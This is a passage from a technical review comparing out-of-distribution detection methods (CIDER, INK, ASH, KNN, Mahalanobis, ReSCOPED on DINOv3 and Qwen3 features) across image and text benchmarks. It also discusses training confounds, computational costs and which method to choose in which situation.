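| iSUN | 75.0% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| Textures | 57.2% | 43.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Average | 60.2% | 46.9% | 86.1% | 87.7% |

LSUN accounts for half of the reduction in average FPR95. Excluding LSUN, average FPR95 still falls from 63.0% to 54.6%, but average AUROC hardly changes (85.4% and 85.5%). On Places365, the energy score on the cross-entropy network has an AUROC of 76.4%. CIDER's AUROC is three points lower than that and four points lower than that of contrastive training.

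Some of these differences could be due to chance. Over three runs, CIDER's FPR95 on LSUN averaged 22.0%, so the 16.2% in the table came from a better-than-average run. Its average FPR95 over all five sets was stable, at 46.5% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the overall gain on CIFAR-100 is real. On CIFAR-10, CIDER's advantage over supervised contrastive training is 1.6 points (13.0% against 14.6%), about the size of the variation between runs.

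### Training differences besides the loss

The cross-entropy and CIDER networks differ in more than their loss. Ming and colleagues trained with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and with the contrastive losses, including CIDER, for 500. The contrastive losses also use two altered versions of each image, so CIDER processed 50 million images in training and the cross-entropy network 10 million. The learning rate started at 0.5 for CIDER and 0.1 for cross-entropy, and it followed different schedules. Training a cross-entropy network with CIDER's schedule and augmentation would show how much of the 17.7-point gain comes from the loss.

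The comparison between supervised contrastive training and CIDER is cleaner, because both used the same number of epochs, batch size, learning rate and temperature. But CIDER has an extra setting, the rate $\alpha$ at which prototypes change, and the reported 46.9% is the best result over several values of $\alpha$ on the same five OOD sets used for testing. This makes the figure somewhat optimistic, although Ming and colleagues found that detection stayed competitive over a wide range of values.

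Tuning doesn't require the test sets. Burapacheep and Li, for example, tuned INK's temperature on noisy ID images. These images are a poor substitute for unfamiliar classes, but a user could at least tune every method on them equally.

### ImageNet and the choice of architecture

Burapacheep and Li compared INK with post-hoc scores on ImageNet, following the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The strongest post-hoc score they tested on a ResNet-50 was ASH, which removes small feature values and changes the rest before computing the energy score. They repeated the test with ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. The table gives the average AUROC over three far-OOD sets and the AUROC on the near-OOD set NINCO, both in percent.

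| Method | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, NINCO | ViT-B-16, far | ViT-B-16, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, energy | 89.9 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| Cross-entropy, ASH | 94.5 | 83.4 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| Cross-entropy, ViM | 90.0 | 78.6 | 92.5 | 84.6 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 61.6 | 62.4 | 92.6 | 86.5 |
| CIDER, KNN | 92.0 | 82.4 | 89.7 | 85.2 |
| INK | 96.8 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 84.6 |

On the ResNet-50, INK is the best detector on both tests. Its FPR95 is 15.3% on the far-OOD sets and 48.2% on NINCO, compared with 19.5% and 53.0% for ASH. CIDER does worse than ASH and slightly worse than supervised contrastive training with KNN, which has an AUROC of 92.5% on the far-OOD sets and 84.2% on NINCO.

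The result reverses on the transformer. The plain Mahalanobis score on an ordinary ViT-B-16 beats INK by 3.5 points on the far-OOD sets and by 2 points on NINCO, and ASH is barely better than chance. Therefore, neither shaped training nor any single post-hoc score reliably improves detection at this scale.

The reason for INK's success on the ResNet-50 is also unclear. The post-hoc scores used a standard network from the Torchvision library, while INK started from a network pretrained with a supervised contrastive loss and trained it for another 100 epochs. Comparing INK with CIDER doesn't isolate the cause, because the two differ in both loss and score. Computing KNN and ASH on INK's network would show whether its success comes from its features or its score.

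Post-hoc scores compete well with the simpler training methods too. ASH, which needs no retraining, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 93.2% for ELogitNorm with the same architecture and OOD sets. The two approaches might work well together, but ASH depends on the sizes of individual feature values, which a new loss could change.

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, shaped training loses its advantage when the OOD classes are most similar to the training classes. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, an ordinary ResNet-34 had an AUROC of 77.5% with the energy score and 75.9% with the maximum softmax probability, while INK had 74.4% and CIDER 73.3%. INK did better than the ordinary network on TinyImageNet, the other near-OOD set (84.2% against 81.3% for the energy score), and on the far-OOD sets (85.3% against 81.0% for ViM, the best-performing score on the ordinary network).

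### Differences between ordinary networks

All these comparisons use one ordinary network as the baseline, and the results depend heavily on how that network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including adversarial training, augmentations, contrastive pretraining and recent high-accuracy schedules. They tested 21 post-hoc scores on every network, using eight OOD sets grouped as near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

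Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it, so accuracy barely predicts detection performance in the higher range. Most of the networks below 76.2% had adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so the rise may reflect that one technique. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularization, such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images. Strong regularization compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more.

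The best score depends on the network. Differences among the four groups of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the interaction between network and score explained 21%, far more than either the network or the score alone. Without the near-OOD sets, which are hard for every score, the interaction explained 33%.

SCALE, which also rescales features before computing the energy score, had the best average rank, but it was only 5.2 out of 21. SCALE, ASH and ReAct, which clips large feature values, all did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50. Researchers usually develop new scores on that network, so these three may be overfitted to it. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in several layers, and fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries, lost only about two AUROC points on average when applied to the other recipes.

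Krumpl and colleagues tuned the scores' settings for every network on a validation set that included OOD images. This makes the comparison between recipes fairer, but a user without OOD data could expect somewhat worse results. A shaped method that had no such data would also be at a disadvantage when compared with their results.

Their results give another reason to match accuracy when comparing losses. The table shows how well three scores separate OOD images from correctly classified ID images, OOD images from misclassified ID images, and correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. The values are AUROC averaged over the 56 networks.

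| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

A loss that improves accuracy will tend to improve detection with the maximum softmax probability, even if it makes OOD images no easier to recognise. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while the two AUROC values in the first row stay the same, overall AUROC rises from 83.8% to 86.1%. The same rise in accuracy does not change overall AUROC with GRAM.

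None of the 56 networks was trained with a method designed for OOD detection. The study is strong evidence that training affects detection, but it doesn't test whether pushing features towards a chosen distribution is a good way to improve it.

### Predicting which score will suit a network

If the best score depends on the network, a user without OOD data needs some way to choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict the best score from neural collapse. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four small-image datasets with three kinds of loss. They grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space.

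On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the OOD data got further from the ID data. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID features. Scores that use class centres or decision boundaries did better when collapse was stronger, while those that use gradients or the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when it was weaker.

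Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took eight measurements of collapse from the training features and the last layer's weights. For each score, they used these measurements to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the score will be among the best. They fitted the regressions on one architecture, VGG-13, and applied them to another, ResNet-18. The resulting shortlists reduced regret, the gap to the best possible score, by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score.

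This overstates the benefit to a user, because a shortlist's regret is that of its best member, and the user doesn't know which member that is. Even a randomly chosen shortlist of several scores therefore has an advantage over a single fixed score. The error measure, AUGRC, also reflects how well a score identifies misclassified images, so a score that does well on it may not be the best for OOD detection alone.

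The result still matters for shaped training, which changes collapse and therefore probably changes which scores work. Testing a shaped network with a score that suits the standard network could underestimate how well the shaped one detects out-of-distribution inputs. More often, researchers make the reverse mistake by choosing a score for their new loss and applying it to the baseline too.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found a way to change the features after training that takes little compute. They projected each feature vector onto the directions of greatest variance in the training features, then computed the usual scores. Using one set of directions for all classes improved many scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned transformers, using the predicted class's directions worked better.

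### Frozen features from large pretrained networks

The strongest challenge to shaped training comes from networks that were not trained on the user's labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) took features from frozen networks, including the image network DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3. They fitted two detectors to these features, using ID data without class labels.

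The first detector is a Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian for all the ID data. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. This gives an estimate of $s(z) = \nabla \log p(z)$, the direction in which the density rises most steeply, and the detector computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\nabla \cdot s(z)}$$

For a standard Gaussian with $d$ features, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T$ is the squared length of $z$ divided by $d$. $T$ is close to 1 for typical vectors and 0 at the mean, so ReSCOPED tests typicality rather than density. The typical value may not be 1 for other distributions, so the detector learns the usual range of $T$ from the ID data and flags inputs outside it.

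ReSCOPED on the large version of DINOv3 had an AUROC of 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. This is well above DRL's 80.9% and about equal to what Ren and colleagues got with a fine-tuned transformer, although DINOv3 was trained without labels.

Network size matters far more than the choice between the two detectors. The next table gives AUROC in percent. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200 are SSB-hard and NINCO.

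| DINOv3 version | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200 against near-OOD, Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4 | 86.4 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| Base | 92.3 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Large | 97.0 | 96.9 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

In the comparison by Ding, Liu and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored by maximum softmax probability reached 83.3% on the ImageNet-200 test. The small DINOv3 is much worse, the base version roughly matches it at best, and only the large version is clearly better. A user who can't run a large network may still do better by training a small classifier with labels.

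The success of the single Gaussian counts against the argument for shaped training. Features from 100 or 200 classes are unlikely to follow one Gaussian closely, and Barkley and colleagues found no sign that larger networks make them do so. In the larger networks, the Mahalanobis distances of ID images spread out more, but those of OOD images increased even more. Detection improved without the features fitting the Gaussian better, because the network encoded the difference between ID and OOD images.

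The results for language are less uniform. In the CLINC150 test, the detector must recognise requests that fall outside 150 known types, and in the SST test, it must tell film reviews from other kinds of text. The first three rows use BERT, an older language model. The fine-tuned version was trained on in-domain text and an auxiliary dataset.

| Features and detector | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
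| Frozen BERT, Mahalanobis | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Frozen BERT, ReSCOPED | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Mahalanobis | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| Frozen Qwen3-4B, Mahalanobis | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| Frozen Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED | 90.0% | 94.9% |

Qwen3-4B is much better on CLINC150, but on SST it does slightly worse than even the frozen BERT with the Mahalanobis score. Larger models make the two detectors agree more closely but don't always improve them.

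The image results provide little evidence about objects that are rare in DINOv3's pretraining data, because the roughly 1.7 billion images it learned from almost certainly include many objects from the OOD sets. This overlap is not a drawback for a user whose inputs are everyday photographs. Medical or industrial images may still need features trained for the task, since the earlier DINOv2 was weak on unseen classes in the single-domain tests by Yang and colleagues.

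### Shaping a pretrained network

Shaped training could in principle improve a large pretrained network, but the available evidence comes from smaller networks and is mixed. Ming and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes for 10 epochs. With the KNN score, CIDER beat supervised contrastive training on all the OOD sets. This result favours CIDER's loss over another contrastive loss, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped, because the comparison didn't include the original network.

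Burapacheep and Li's ViT-B-16 results are more discouraging for shaped training. They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer for 100 epochs, and both INK and CIDER performed worse than the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary ViT-B-16. Teacher-Guided Training also gained little when the classifier started from DINOv2.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning on a fixed list of classes removes information that the features gained in pretraining. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a small projection head with the shaped loss would be safer. A fair test would compare the head's features with the frozen features and with those of a second head trained with cross-entropy, using the same scores for all three. Training only a head takes little enough compute to repeat many times, so such a test could settle whether a chosen distribution improves features that are already good.

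### Costs

Retraining the network is the main extra work that shaped training requires. At test time, the methods differ mostly because of the score they use. The figures below are for ImageNet unless marked otherwise in the table, and the times exclude running the network that computes the features.

| Method | Extra training | Storage | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | None | 25 MB with 2,048 features | One matrix product |
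| KNN, all training features | None | 10 GB with 2,048 features | 336 microseconds |
| KNN, 1% of training features | None | 0.1 GB | 3.6 microseconds |
| INK | 100 epochs of fine-tuning | About 0.5 MB with 128 features | 0.27 microseconds |
| CIDER | 500 epochs on CIFAR | As for KNN | As for KNN |
| ReSCOPED on Qwen3-4B | Two minutes for the diffusion model | 8 million parameters, about 32 MB | 5.4 milliseconds |

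INK's speed matters for a service that scores very large numbers of images. For a single image, the full KNN search adds only a third of a millisecond. INK also does not need to store features from the training data, which helps if those data are private. The Mahalanobis score does not need to store them either.

Using a frozen network for detection adds almost no computation if the application already runs that network. Barkley and colleagues applied ReSCOPED to the features Qwen3 computes as it processes a prompt, so a system could reject an unfamiliar request before generating an answer. For someone who only needs a small image classifier, a detector that uses the large DINOv3 may require much more computation than the classifier itself.

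Shaped training doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. INK's training loss gave an accuracy of 76.6% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, it gave 74.3%, compared with 75.0% for cross-entropy. CIDER was 0.8 points more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. These small differences are hard to interpret because the training schedules also differed. Both papers trained a separate linear classifier on the finished features to measure accuracy, and a user would have to do the same.

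### Choosing a method by situation

| Situation | Start with | Role of shaped training |
|---|---|---|
| A finished ResNet with the original training recipe | ASH or SCALE, with KNN as a check | Consider INK if retraining is possible and the gain justifies it |
| A finished ResNet with strong regularization or an unknown recipe | KNN, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis score | Retrain only if several scores fail |
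| A finished vision transformer | The Mahalanobis score, with and without rescaled features | Little support so far |
| Everyday photographs, and a large network is affordable | Frozen DINOv3 features with one Gaussian | Try a small shaped head on the frozen features |
| A small new classifier, mainly far-OOD inputs | Cross-entropy with KNN | Test ELogitNorm first, then CIDER or PALM |
| A small new classifier, mainly near-OOD inputs | Cross-entropy with the energy score and KNN | DRL is worth testing, but its results need an independent repeat |
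| Images from one specialised domain | A frozen DINOv2 filter followed by the classifier's own features | Use Teacher-Guided Training if only one network can run |
| Very high volume, or no permission to store training features | The Mahalanobis score | INK, if the network is convolutional |
| Requests to a language model | One Gaussian on the model's own features | Not needed at first |
| An application that needs a feature density, for example to generate outliers | A density fitted to the existing features | Use a full target distribution if that fit is poor, and check it on held-out images |
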